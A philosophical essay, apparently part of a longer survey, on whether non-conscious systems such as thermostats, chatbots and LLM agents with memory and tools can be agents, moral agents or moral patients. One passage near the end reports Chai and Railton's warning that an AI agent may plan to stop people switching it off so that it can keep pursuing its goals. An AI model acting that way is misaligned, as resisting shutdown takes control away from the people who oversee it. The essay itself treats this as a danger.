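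Empowerment measures the control available to a system. It does not measure whether the system uses that control or can do better or worse by any norm of its own, so a high value does not establish that the system is an agent. A low value does not rule out agency either. A prisoner in a cell has far less influence over what she will see next than she had outside, but she can still plan her appeal.

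### Control in both directions

Abel and colleagues think agency may also require what they call *plasticity*, which measures how much a system's observations influence its actions. A music box has none, because it plays the same tune whatever happens around it. A seismograph has some, because its pen responds to the ground, but it has no empowerment, because the pen has no effect on later earthquakes.

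"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob play poker. Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so Bob's influence on Alice equals how much she responds to him. If Alice has more chips, she can make more kinds of bet, which gives her more empowerment and Bob more opportunity to respond.

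They also prove that a system cannot maximize both over the same period. To illustrate this, they imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse has no control but always gets new information to respond to. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from the light except what it has just done. In the rooms between, the lever works more often the further right the room is.

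Abel and colleagues speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if both its plasticity and its empowerment are above zero. This would exclude the music box and the seismograph, but also the robot on the grid, even though the robot has 2.32 bits of empowerment on open floor. Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in an environment without chance. In such an environment, the robot's earlier actions already determine everything it observes, so its observations carry no further information that could influence what it does next.

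One of their replies is that a robot with limited memory may not remember what it did, so the grid can seem unpredictable to it. They suggest that a version of plasticity based on the robot's internal states could account for this. One could also suppose that someone chose the wall positions at random before the robot started. A bump would then give the robot new information, and a robot that turned away from walls would have some plasticity. The robot and the walls would be the same as before, but the verdict would change because the observer now treated this layout as one of several that the robot might have met.

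The mirror result also creates a difficulty for the proposal. A system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the system's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If the system has some of both, so does the environment, which then counts as an agent too. This is right for Alice and Bob, but it would make the row of rooms an agent whenever the mouse is one. Two-way influence may be necessary for agency, but it does not distinguish an agent from its environment.

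### Boundaries that systems maintain

Enactivists hold that some boundaries, such as a bacterium's membrane, exist whether or not anyone draws them, because the system itself maintains them. By contrast, Bratman's theory of planning and the software based on it largely assume that an agent is distinct from its surroundings, as *Agency in the Age of AI* notes.

Disturbing a boundary is one way to tell whether it is of this kind or was drawn by an observer. If the person with the stick cuts her hand, the skin heals within days, but her body doesn't regrow the stick if she drops it. She may pick it up again, and if she relied on it every day, she would probably replace it when it broke. That would be some reason to say that she and the stick had become a unit. In either case, the answer depends on what happens to her and the stick rather than on how someone describes them.

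Philosophers who study causal powers have reached a similar view of organisms. Tugby's *Organic Powers* discusses a theory that organisms are all and only the things with self-directed powers, which act on whatever has them. An acid's power to corrode acts on something else, such as a metal, whereas a plant's power to heal acts on the plant itself. Tugby finds the approach promising and notes that self-directed powers closely resemble the self-producing functions that interest philosophers of biology. If the theory is right, an organism differs from its surroundings in what its powers act on.

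A cell repairs its membrane whether or not anyone watches long enough to see it, just as the rock erodes even if the observer leaves after ten seconds. A defender of frame-dependence can reply that an observer still needs a frame to detect the repair, since over a thousandth of a second the membrane looks like just a thin wall. But this shows only that detecting the repair depends on the frame, not that the repair itself does.

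*Agency in the Age of AI* describes attempts to define an agent's boundary statistically, using a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Anyone who knows the values of these variables learns nothing more about the inside by studying the outside. In one version of the idea, living things maintain boundaries at several scales at once. For example, a liver cell maintains its membrane while the body maintains its skin. An observer then has to choose between these boundaries, and also has to choose the variables in which to look for a blanket. Abel and colleagues list Markov blankets among the ways to formalise the boundary in a reference frame, so both sides of the dispute use the same tool.

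Still, choosing between existing boundaries is different from creating one. A geographer chooses which mountain to measure, but her choice doesn't affect its height. Similarly, whether a liver cell is an agent is a different question from whether the person is, and each question can have its own correct answer. Some boundaries will remain vague, as with Bickhard's crabgrass, but that doesn't mean an observer can decide where one plant ends.

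The opposing case is therefore strong for organisms, although it establishes only one of the four properties. It is much weaker for most software. Engineers decide whether an AI agent consists of a language model alone or also includes its stored notes, its tools and the program that runs it. If they change their minds, usually no process restores the original boundary. A program that checked its own files and replaced any that someone had altered might be an exception. Anyone could find out which files it protects by deleting them one at a time, and the result would not depend on where its designers thought the program ended.

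## Whether a system without consciousness can have moral standing or responsibility

A program that repairs its own files may have a boundary that nobody defined for it. It doesn't follow that the program deserves blame for what it does, or that deleting it wrongs it. Responsibility and moral patiency don't always occur together. For example, people can wrong a newborn baby, but the baby isn't yet responsible for anything.

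The reverse case would be an agent that can do wrong but cannot be wronged. Floridi and Sanders dismissed this in 2004 as "utterly unrealistic", arguing that nothing could affect such an agent. Formosa and colleagues think a machine without consciousness might be an example. People could damage it, but it would have no experience of its interests being promoted or frustrated. Their suggestion makes two assumptions that need separate defences: that a system can be responsible without consciousness, and that only conscious beings can be wronged.

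### Doing wrong without feeling anything

Many philosophers think that moral agency requires consciousness. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a system without conscious experience could have each of the four capacities that a moral agent needs.

Semler thinks a moral agent must be capable of intentional action, which she understands much as the intentional account does. For example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and this desire can lead her to pick one up even if having the desire doesn't feel like anything. A moral agent also needs moral concepts. A system that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept of pain, but it could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain affects how they act and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the system to know its obligations.

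The agent must also respond to moral reasons. Aleks can take a short path home, on which he would injure a bystander, or a longer one that hurts nobody. He has to notice the danger to the bystander, count it against the short path and be able to change his route because of it. Someone who followed a moral rulebook might do all this without understanding why injuring the bystander is wrong, so Semler also requires moral understanding. Drawing on the philosopher Alison Hills, she describes it as a set of abilities, such as explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and reaching the right conclusion in a similar but new case.

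Semler's opponents focus on concepts and understanding. Raffaele Rodogno imagines a blind person with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She could infer most of what sighted people infer about colours, but he thinks she couldn't fully grasp why a colour makes people feel calm or happy. Similarly, he thinks someone without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler replies that the blind person still has the concept of red and can learn how colours affect people.

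Carissa Véliz argues for a weaker requirement, that a moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are but needn't have felt every kind of pain. Semler answers that a little experience doesn't explain as much as Véliz supposes. Having felt ordinary sadness isn't enough to know what depression is like, and people can see that it is wrong to harm an octopus although they can't imagine what an octopus feels.

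These examples don't fully answer the objection, because everyone in them is conscious. People may care about an octopus's pain because they know what pain is, even if they don't know what it is like for an octopus. Semler also cites drivers who brake without being aware of it, but those drivers consciously decided to go somewhere, so the example doesn't show that a being with no conscious experience could act.

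Semler accepts that nothing that currently exists understands morality without being conscious, and that her claim is partly speculative. Her best case is a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly like a person but experiences nothing. Suppose a zombie injures someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. If it lacks only the feeling of having done wrong, Semler doesn't see why that should excuse it. Philosophers who base responsibility on emotions such as guilt will answer that the missing feeling is what matters, and she doesn't expect to persuade them. She claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. This seems fair, since anyone who requires consciousness should explain why only feeling could provide moral understanding.

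Existing machines are still far from the zombie. Formosa and colleagues describe a toaster with a light that warns people when the toaster is too hot to touch. Its designer had safety in mind, but the toaster doesn't deliberate. Even a toaster that switched on the light because it had concluded that it ought to warn people could deliberate about only one thing. Formosa and colleagues would consider attributing limited moral agency only to a system that could weigh ethical principles in a wide range of new situations, and they admit that its apparent deliberation might be just pattern matching. In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that the AI systems of the time lacked mental states and therefore did not act intentionally.

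### The company and its directors

Companies may already be moral agents that have no consciousness of their own. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this view in *Group Agency* (2011), partly by showing that a group's judgements can differ from those of all its members. Suppose three directors agree that their company should fit a filter to a factory chimney if, and only if, the smoke is harmful, the filter works and the company can afford it.

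| | Is the smoke harmful? | Does the filter work? | Can the company afford it? | Should it fit the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director opposes the filter, but a majority answers yes to each of the three questions on which the decision depends. If the company follows the majority on everything, its judgements contradict one another. To stay consistent, it can let the three answers decide and install a filter that no director would have chosen. List and Pettit think a group that organises its judgements this way can be an agent in its own right. They consider it fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions, none of which refers to experience: it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and has control over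 which one it takes.

The obvious objection is that companies have conscious members. A company may be able to judge that smoke is harmful only because its directors know what it is like to struggle for breath. Semler acknowledges this objection and doesn't rely on companies in her own argument, which is meant to cover agents that contain no consciousness.

The objection seems right about what companies show. They may show that a responsible agent need not have a point of view of its own, but not that responsibility could exist without consciousness anywhere. The table would be the same if programs replaced the directors one at a time and gave the same answers. Whether the company would still be responsible after the last replacement depends on whether the programs could understand why harm matters, and Semler and Véliz disagree about that.

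### Decisions that may need a person

Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* that if engineers built a moral agent without consciousness, people could still have reason to prefer one over the other when choosing between it and an equally competent human for some moral decisions. The argument rests on two asymmetries. The *moral status asymmetry* is that only the human is also a moral patient. The *affective asymmetry* is that humans feel emotions such as guilt, while the machine has at most functional equivalents.

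In one of Semler's examples, a mechanic must decide whether to move a customer up the queue because she is rushing home to her sick cat. The customer needs her case considered properly and her car mended, and a machine could do both. In another, a military commander decides whether to send a soldier on an operation that may kill her. Semler thinks a person should make this decision, because a military unit depends on a feeling of being in it together and because the commander ought to feel the weight of the decision. Semler has similar doubts about artificial jurors, partly because they could never be in the defendant's position.

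Companies raise a similar issue. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have a functional equivalent of guilt, since it can accept that it did wrong, pay compensation and change the practices that led to the harm. Semler agrees that this is useful, but she thinks that after an oil spill people also want someone to feel bad about it, which a company as such can't do.

The affective argument may prove less than it seems to, because some human commanders feel very little when they send soldiers into danger, and this doesn't by itself disqualify them from command. Semler could reply that people can reasonably expect a human commander to feel something and think worse of her if she doesn't, but it would make no sense to expect this of the machine.

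On Semler's view, the moral status asymmetry means that the machine would have to sacrifice itself to save a person from even a minor violation of her rights. People could destroy it for a mistake, or punish it for something it hadn't done, without wronging it. The machine could truthfully say that it was innocent, but unlike a woman punished for someone else's crime, it would have no complaint of injustice. Calling it responsible would then mean that it acted for moral reasons and that it makes sense to correct it, but would leave out much of what people normally mean by deserving punishment.

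All this depends on the claim that only conscious beings are moral patients, which Semler assumes and does not defend.

### Status that comes from relationships

The philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh reject that claim. The usual approach is to find out what something is like, for example whether it can suffer, and then decide how to treat it. Gunkel objects that nobody can directly observe another being's experience, even another person's. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) explains that he would ask how a machine relates to us instead of what it is. Coeckelbergh similarly thinks that moral status grows through social practices. He points out that people go by how others appear to them, and concludes that appearance and behaviour might be enough for machines too. This extends the status claim about agency to moral patients.

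Semler replies that people can rely on appearances with one another because they already know that other humans are conscious. They can't assume this of a machine, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence.

Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, contrasts realism with social relationism, his name for the view of Coeckelbergh and Gunkel. He imagines a robot gardener that communicates well with people. Whenever its mowing or weeding isn't good enough, its owner treats it in ways that make it show convincing signs of distress. A realist thinks there are facts about whether the robot feels distress and whether the owner is doing wrong, and that a whole society could be mistaken about both. A social relationist thinks these questions have no correct answers beyond the attitudes the society comes to adopt.

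Torrance defends realism by comparing the robot's pain to life on a distant planet. Scientists may disagree about what evidence would show that there is life there, but its existence doesn't depend on them. He also imagines future robots holding a convention for the 500th anniversary of Alan Turing's birth. Some argue that there is no fact about whether humans can be happy or suffer beyond what robots agree on. A woman with toothache who overheard them would hardly accept that her pain depended on what they agreed.

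This argument is convincing about experience but less conclusive about moral status. A relationist could grant that the toothache is real and still say that its moral importance comes from relationships. Torrance thinks experience and moral status are hard to separate, because thinking of a creature as conscious means thinking of it as having needs and faring well or badly, and how others fare is a central concern of ethics.

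### The animal in the net

The relational view has the most difficulty with a suffering being that nobody relates to. Suppose a discarded fishing net traps an animal of an undiscovered species on the sea floor, and the animal is in pain for days. Nobody has any attitude towards it or custom of caring for its kind. If moral status comes from relationships, the animal seems to have no moral status.

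A relationist can reply that relationships include more than affection or acquaintance. The crew affected the animal by dropping the net, and perhaps that is enough to give them duties towards it. But the net also landed on some rocks, and the crew has no duties towards the rocks. The difference is presumably that the animal can suffer, which is a fact about the animal.

Another reply is that anyone who raises the question is already relating to the animal, as people do when they hear the story and feel sorry for it. That may be true, but the animal was in pain before anyone told the story.

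Relationists could also offer their view as an account of how people come to *recognise* moral patients. It would then serve as a good warning against ignoring a being merely because nobody can prove that it has experiences. This is probably their best reply, but it implies that a being can have a moral status that nobody has recognised, as realists hold.

### The machine that people love

Torrance worries about a future with vast numbers of appealing machines that feel nothing, in which people meet the machines' apparent needs with resources they could have spent on human needs. He also worries about the reverse, a future in which machines suffer and people believe they don't. He doesn't see how relationism could properly account for either mistake.

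A relationist might accept the first result. She could say that a society that has really made such machines part of its life does owe them something, and that calling this a waste assumes that only experience matters. She could add that people may come to see their earlier attitudes as too generous or too harsh. But on her view they would have changed their practices, not discovered that they had been wrong.

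Love might provide a better standard than custom. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson described resentment, gratitude and mutual love as reactive attitudes, which people have towards those they have a relationship with. When we love someone, we care about her for her own sake, which is close to treating her as a moral patient. If love for a machine without consciousness could be fitting, the machine might be a moral patient too. Under this standard, a whole society can be wrong about moral standing, because an attitude can be unfitting even if everyone has it.

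The argument needs an account of what makes the love fitting. If the love is fitting because the machine can understand people and keep its promises, the machine's moral standing rests on those abilities, and love is a response to them. If love is enough by itself, the argument also gives moral standing to things that lack it. A sailor can love her boat and look after it for its own sake, but a vandal who sinks it wrongs the sailor, not the boat.

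Semler says people can't have authentic friendships or romances with machines that feel nothing, however real the human's feelings are. In her example, Ernie thinks Bert loves him, but Bert is only pretending, so their relationship isn't authentic. This seems right about friendship and romance, but it doesn't settle who is a moral patient. Parents love a newborn who can't yet love them back, and the baby still matters for its own sake.

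### What designers owe to users

Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, is a real example of an appealing machine. Pasandi and Pasandi report that it had over 25 million users by 2023 and that roughly half of them treated it as a romantic partner. In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, the company removed romantic and sexual conversation without warning, and many users grieved. In the app's Reddit forum, the share of posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. An earlier study of forum posts had found that users felt Replika had needs of its own that they had to look after.

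Pasandi and Pasandi respond to such cases with a framework that bases moral consideration on relational engagement instead of verified inner states. They sort interactions into four tiers. The lowest includes calculators and search engines, for which ordinary product safety is enough. The second covers systems that adapt to their users, such as recommendation algorithms, whose developers must be open about how the adaptation works. The third covers systems that remember their users and mirror their emotions, and their designers are also accountable for the attachments that result. The highest tier includes companions like Replika, whose makers must protect vulnerable users and help people through any change to a companion's personality.

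These duties are reasonable, but nearly all of them are owed to the users. Pasandi and Pasandi justify them by saying that the relationship is real *for the human participant* and that designers knowingly built the features that create attachment. A realist who is certain that Replika feels nothing could accept them all, so they do little to show that the chatbot is a moral patient.

The highest tier also requires "precautionary moral consideration", which may be for the system's own sake. Pasandi and Pasandi argue that wrongly denying moral standing to a system that might be conscious risks real suffering, whereas wrongly granting it risks only unnecessary caution. But this argument depends on the chance that the system is conscious, so it brings back consciousness, which the framework was supposed to do without. Torrance's worry about wasted resources also suggests that wrongly granting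 moral standing could have serious consequences.

### Vulcans and zombies

Formosa and colleagues hold that a moral patient must be able to consciously register whether its interests are being promoted or frustrated, but need not feel pleasure or pain. A Vulcan, named after the unemotional people in *Star Trek*, could consciously register that one of its projects had failed without feeling bad about it, and would still be a moral patient. They call this view plausible but say that it needs much more defence and may have trouble with ecosystems, which some people regard as moral patients.

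Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, argues that anyone who accepts Vulcans, conscious beings that feel no happiness or suffering, as moral patients will find it hard to keep consciousness as a requirement for moral standing. He begins with two conflicting judgements. David Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan, while David DeGrazia concludes that nothing is at stake for angels who have aims but no feelings. Shepherd finds both judgements somewhat compelling.

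If Chalmers is right that Vulcans matter, something other than pleasure or pain has to explain why. Consciousness alone doesn't seem to explain it either. Andrew Lee imagines a world whose only inhabitant has a single experience, of slight brightness. Lee and Shepherd both think this experience has no value in itself, and Shepherd doesn't see why adding more similarly neutral experiences would change that. Shepherd also imagines brain tissue grown in a laboratory that has rich and varied visual experiences but no interests, and this tissue doesn't seem to be a moral patient.

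A Vulcan has goals and projects, which the tissue lacks, but a zombie could also have them and keep track of its progress. Shepherd concludes that people who think Vulcans matter are under pressure to say that consciousness isn't necessary for moral status.

One way to resist this is to agree with DeGrazia that Vulcans don't matter, which would mean giving up the view of Formosa and colleagues. Another is to say that interests and consciousness have value only in combination. G. E. Moore thought that a whole could be worth far more than its separate parts, and a Vulcan's conscious awareness of its own interests might be such a whole. Shepherd finds this implausible because zombies can register interests too. But that doesn't refute the proposal, which is that interests must be registered *consciously* to count. Its supporters still have to explain why consciousness makes this difference,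 and they can't answer that it feels good or bad.

### Agency without standing

A defender of moral standing for zombies can require goals like those of Chalmers's Vulcans, who want to advance science and help those around them. Such goals go well beyond self-maintenance, so the requirement excludes a bacterium swimming towards sugar, even though the bacterium is an agent in the enactive sense. Without the requirement, Shepherd's argument might appear to support moral standing for bacteria, because if interests can count without experience, perhaps theirs do too. Yet hardly anyone thinks that people wrong bacteria by washing their hands.

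Interacting with an environment is also not enough to make a system morally responsible. A bacterium regulates its exchange with its surroundings but has no idea of right and wrong. Greater skill at interacting would not be enough either. A robot could respond fluently to everyone it met and still be unable to treat an injury to one of them as a reason to stop what it was doing.

Interactive agency alone doesn't make a system responsible or a moral patient, but it can change what people owe one another. A dog isn't a moral agent, but because it acts for itself, its owner has to keep it away from children it might bite. A parked bicycle requires less precaution because it doesn't act for itself. The makers and users of a machine that adapts to its surroundings have a duty similar to the dog owner's to anticipate what it may do, whether or not it feels anything. The dog's owner also owes something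 to the dog because it can suffer, and its ability to act for itself wouldn't be enough to create that duty.

### Taking part in social life

Legal status can be much easier to obtain than moral status. In 2017, New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person without anyone having to show that the river had experiences. Parliament did this in recognition of the relationship between the river and the Māori people who live along it, and gave the river guardians to act on its behalf.

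The legal theorist Gunther Teubner proposed in 2006 that participation in social life could be a basis for giving non-humans legal status. When people deal with a trading program, they try to anticipate what it will do, and what it does depends on what they do. Teubner thought the law could treat such a program as a party to the exchange, whatever was going on inside it. He expected animals to need a different status that mainly protects them.

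Participation is a sensible basis for deciding who can make a contract, because courts mostly need to know who is bound by it and who will pay. It is a poor basis for deciding whom the law should protect, since a patient in a coma takes almost no part in social life but needs more protection than most people. A trading program may complete thousands of transactions a day and need no protection. A legislature could let the program make contracts without protecting it for its own sake, just as it can forbid cruelty to horses without letting them make contracts.

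## How to assess a non-conscious system by its interactions

Someone who has to decide whether a trading program can make contracts, or how closely to supervise it, needs to describe how the program deals with people and other systems. The interactive accounts suggest six questions:

- Where does the system's boundary lie, and does the system maintain it?
- What does the system change, and what changes the system?
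- Does it start the exchange with its surroundings, and does it regulate the exchange once it is under way?
- Whose norms determine whether it has succeeded or failed?
- What remains of its abilities when someone replaces its partners or tools?
- Who treats it as answerable for what it does?

This list combines several authors' work and is not an established test. The question about boundaries comes from Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction and Abel and colleagues' reference frames. The questions about regulation and norms come from Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency, and the one about answerability comes from Timaite and Castelle. The question about replacement adapts the thought experiment of stopping an interaction while leaving the past unchanged. These authors disagree about what agency is, so most would probably consider at least one question irrelevant.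 Nobody has tested whether two assessors using the list on the same system would agree.

An assessor can answer most of the questions by changing the system or its environment. She can leave it alone for a week to see whether it does anything, give it a new user, take away a tool or change its instructions. A language model's statements about its own aims are weaker evidence, because they may not match how the model works.

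The exercise assumes that the system is not conscious, and the answers can neither confirm nor refute this. The patient paralysed by a drug would do badly on most of the questions even though she has experiences. A system could do well on all of them without feeling anything, so a high score is no evidence of experience. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have phenomenal consciousness, but they add that researchers understand very little about it. If the system turned out to be conscious, every answer could stay the same, though people might owe it much more.

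The table lists verdicts on a wall thermostat, a chatbot that answers one prompt and keeps no record of it, and an agent that combines a language model with stored notes and tools such as a web browser.

| Question | Thermostat | Single-prompt chatbot | Agent with memory and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The casing, which its maker chose | Unclear, and the chatbot doesn't maintain one | Engineers choose it, and the agent seldom maintains it |
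| Influence | Two-way, through the room's temperature | Prompt shapes answer, and answer affects reader | Two-way, through files, websites and people |
| Starting and regulating | Does both by a fixed rule | Doesn't start, and regulates only within its answer | Seldom sets itself a task, but regulates much of the work |
| Norms | The householder's | Its developer's and user's | Its developer's and user's, though it forms sub-goals |
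| After replacement | Everything remains | Everything remains except the conversation | General abilities remain, but the current project may not |
| Answerability | Nobody holds it answerable | Users may blame it, but the blame has no effect on it | Its producer or user usually answers for it |

### Why the answers do not add up

A thermostat turns on the heating when the room cools, without being asked, whereas a chatbot does nothing until it receives a prompt. If an assessor gave a point for starting an exchange, the thermostat would score higher than the chatbot. It would also do well on two-way influence. Yet hardly anyone would consider the thermostat the better candidate for an agent.

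Some engineers count thermostats as agents. An AI textbook by Mackworth and Poole lists them with worms, dogs, aeroplanes and countries, because all of these act in an environment. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, object that this avoids the difficult question of what acting is.

Chai and Railton suggest describing each system by a profile instead of a single score. They list seven capacities:

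- representing the environment, one's own state and the available options
- having goals
- estimating how valuable each option is likely to be
- choosing between options
- planning and monitoring a sequence of actions
- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all this more or less without outside control

A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these features, because it only gives a fixed response to a stimulus. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and periodically checks for dust has somewhat more of them. So does the larva of a sponge, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand might follow the same path as the larva, but only because the current carried it. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the vacuum cleaner and the larva are agents of a limited kind.

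Profiles avoid the absurd result about the thermostat, but they don't determine which capacities a system needs to be an agent at all. Someone who thinks an agent must have norms of its own will deny that the vacuum cleaner is one, however well it maps the room. Two people can use the questions to find out which facts they disagree about, but they need a theory of agency to decide which of those facts matter.

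### Two verdicts on chatbots

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions for agency to systems like ChatGPT. The analysis depends on how a language model works. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text. A program compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. After "Elephants don't play", an untrained model might favour "purple", while a trained one favours "chess". Developers then usually train the model further to produce the kinds of answers people rate highly. The parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model answers a prompt by adding one piece of text at a time, and each new piece becomes part of what it processes next.

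Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that such a model fails the condition of individuality because it neither produces nor sustains itself. People build it and keep its hardware running. Its own activity doesn't directly affect it, since its parameters don't change as it answers. It is also unclear whether the system is the text going through the model, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works in the same way whatever the text is about.

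Barandiaran and Almendros think the model also fails normativity, because nothing is at stake for it. It doesn't deteriorate when its answers are bad, and its developers chose the error that training reduces. They add that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier answers if someone asks it to, but otherwise never does. This is no longer generally true, since, as they mention, developers now train many models to check their reasoning before answering. But finding mistakes unprompted isn't enough for normativity, since a spelling checker does this too, using a standard that comes from its makers.

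They think the model only partly fails the condition of interactional asymmetry, which requires an agent to be an active source of the exchange. The model waits for a prompt, and they compare what it does after that to rolling down a slope. But each piece of text it adds becomes part of its input, so it also changes the slope as it goes.

Barandiaran and Almendros classify the model as an automaton, a system that can work without supervision but cannot define its own identity or norms. An automaton carries out *operations*, which people outside the system define by their results, while an agent defines its own *actions*. Summarising a letter is an action for a secretary and an operation for a model. They suggest the neutral word "task" for both.

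Chatbots have been called "interlocutor automata" for two reasons. They can hold conversations, and they act as intermediaries between people and an enormous stock of digitised writing, so using one is like talking to a library. People wrote most of those texts for some purpose, and the model's answers inherit their purposeful structure. Later training keeps the answers within limits that people find acceptable. An answer can therefore look purposeful from beginning to end even though the model has no purpose in giving it.

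The user contributes to the conversation too, by imagining a person who means the chatbot's replies. The replies themselves come from outside the user, unlike those of an absent friend in an imagined argument. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that the user genuinely experiences a conversation, even though there is no agent at the other end. They don't think treating the chatbot as a partner makes it one, and they cite Torrance's arguments against social relationism in support.

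Their verdict depends on an enactive standard of agency, and they admit that it is hard to deny agency to language models on some other views. On one such view, thinking is drawing inferences from representations of the world. A model that receives a forecast of rain and recommends an umbrella draws the right inference. Although the model has never seen rain, a person reading the same forecast indoors also draws this inference without seeing any.

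Symons and Abumusab apply the same three conditions and reach the opposite conclusion, that chatbots are minimal social agents. They find it implausible that nobody ever really converses with a chatbot, and conclude that a chatbot is an individual at least at the level of conversation, because a conversation has distinguishable participants. A chatbot is also an active source of the exchange, because it shapes its replies by constraints of its own. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, for instance, had 23 built-in rules for ethical conversation. A chatbot also follows norms, since it adapts its replies to what people expect in a conversation.

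The two papers differ mainly on what the conditions require. Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether a chatbot produces its own boundary and norms. Symons and Abumusab ask only whether other people can tell it apart from the other speakers and whether it follows some norms, whoever wrote them. This is much weaker than the original requirement.

The weaker requirement also admits some odd candidates for agency. A ventriloquist's dummy is a distinguishable speaker in a conversation, although only the ventriloquist is an agent. Symons and Abumusab could reply that the dummy's words come from the ventriloquist, whereas a chatbot generates its own. That seems right, but it means that being a distinguishable speaker does little to establish agency. A thermostat is another odd candidate because it regulates its surroundings by a built-in constraint, though Symons and Abumusab could accept it as an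 agent of a very low degree outside the social domain.

Symons and Abumusab accept degrees of agency mainly for a practical reason. Anti-lock brakes adjust the pressure on each wheel faster than a driver can notice. After a crash, an investigator has to separate what the brakes did from what the driver did, whether or not brakes have intentions. Symons and Abumusab think a strict definition of agency makes such work harder. They also worry about chatbots that change how people live together. In May 2023, an influencer was charging a dollar a minute for conversations with a chatbot version of herself, which she marketed as a "virtual girlfriend" to about 1,000 customers. Even if every customer understood and accepted the arrangement, services like this could change what people expect from a partner.

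This is a good reason to ask what effects a chatbot has, but Barandiaran and Almendros could record the same effects and still call the chatbot an automaton. They too think that dismissing language models as mere statistics makes people overlook real risks. Symons and Abumusab agree that a chatbot's status as an agent cannot depend on what its users think of it.

### What memory and tools change

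An early chatbot could recommend a film but not act on the recommendation. In Chai and Railton's example, a user asks an agent to buy her a cinema ticket for a particular evening. Without further instructions, the agent looks up what is showing, checks reviews, considers which films and times she has preferred in the past, and pays for a ticket.

Barandiaran and Almendros list five additions that engineers use to turn a language model into such an agent: memory, planning, checking its own work, tools, and interaction with other agents. They compare the bare model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goal. The notes restore some of his ability to act, and stored text does something similar for the model.

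These additions weaken the objection that language models only react. If the first cinema has sold out, the agent reads this on the website and tries another. Much of its input then results from its own earlier steps rather than a new user prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that memory and tools bring the system closer to interactional asymmetry, but they still deny that it is a genuine agent because it lacks individuality and normativity.

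Barandiaran and Almendros also doubted that such agents would work reliably. In a conversation, a user can ignore a wrong answer, but an agent working alone may build on its own mistakes. They imagined one that makes a cake with 98% accuracy and puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each of 50 independent steps has a 98% chance of being right and nobody corrects the mistakes, the chance of getting them all right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. They reported that agents scored far below people on tests of such tasks, and thought it too early to tell whether these systems could even work *as if* they were agents.

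That doubt is out of date for many kinds of task. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task at which a system's success rate falls to half, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

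A system can hardly complete tasks of this length without correcting some of its own mistakes, so the result supports the claim that agents regulate their work. It doesn't show whose norms they follow, because METR chose the tasks and defined success. It also doesn't mean that the system can run unattended for 16 hours, since that is how long a person would take to do the tasks.

In the July 2026 update of their working paper, Chai and Railton still find that people set most of the goals, and that agents are free mainly to form sub-goals and plans. The ticket agent may decide by itself to look at reviews, but it wouldn't normally decide that its user should go to the cinema. An assessor who asks whether an agent starts things should therefore say whether she means steps within a task or the task itself.

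Self-protection is a harder case because it resembles the self-maintenance of a bacterium. Chai and Railton warn that an agent may plan to stop people switching it off so that it can keep pursuing its goals. On the enactive account, a bacterium seeks sugar because it has to maintain itself, whereas the agent would protect itself because it had a goal to reach. If someone cancelled that goal, the agent would have no further reason to stay switched on. Such behaviour could be very dangerous, but it doesn't show that the agent has norms of its own in the enactive sense.

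The boundary is even less clear for these agents than for a chatbot. Chai and Railton point out that the program driving an autonomous vehicle runs partly in the cloud. Other systems use several agents in a single process, and companies continually update or replace them.

Replacing or removing parts of the ticket agent shows which parts its abilities depend on. Suppose an engineer swaps its language model for another company's but keeps the notes and tools. The new model can probably read the notes and buy the ticket. If the engineer instead keeps the old model and erases the notes, the model will write as fluently as before but will have no record that anyone wants a ticket. The project therefore depends more on the notes than on the particular model. Removing the web browser would also stop the purchase, but dependence alone doesn't make the browser part of the system, just as it doesn't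 make the power station part of the lamp.

These results give some reason to treat the model, notes and tools together as the system that pursues the goal. They are not a reason to call the combination an agent, because a company's filing system can also keep a project going after every employee who started it has left.

Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict on asymmetry is therefore now too harsh for the agents of 2026 that can work through a long task, though it still applies to a chatbot that answers a single prompt. Their verdicts on individuality and normativity still hold for most systems. However, one of their reasons, that answering leaves the model unchanged, is becoming less secure, because Chai and Railton describe methods that let a system adapt its reasoning while it is in use. That reason would no longer hold if a model's own activity changed its parameters. The model might then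 develop something like habits, but it still wouldn't depend on them to continue existing.

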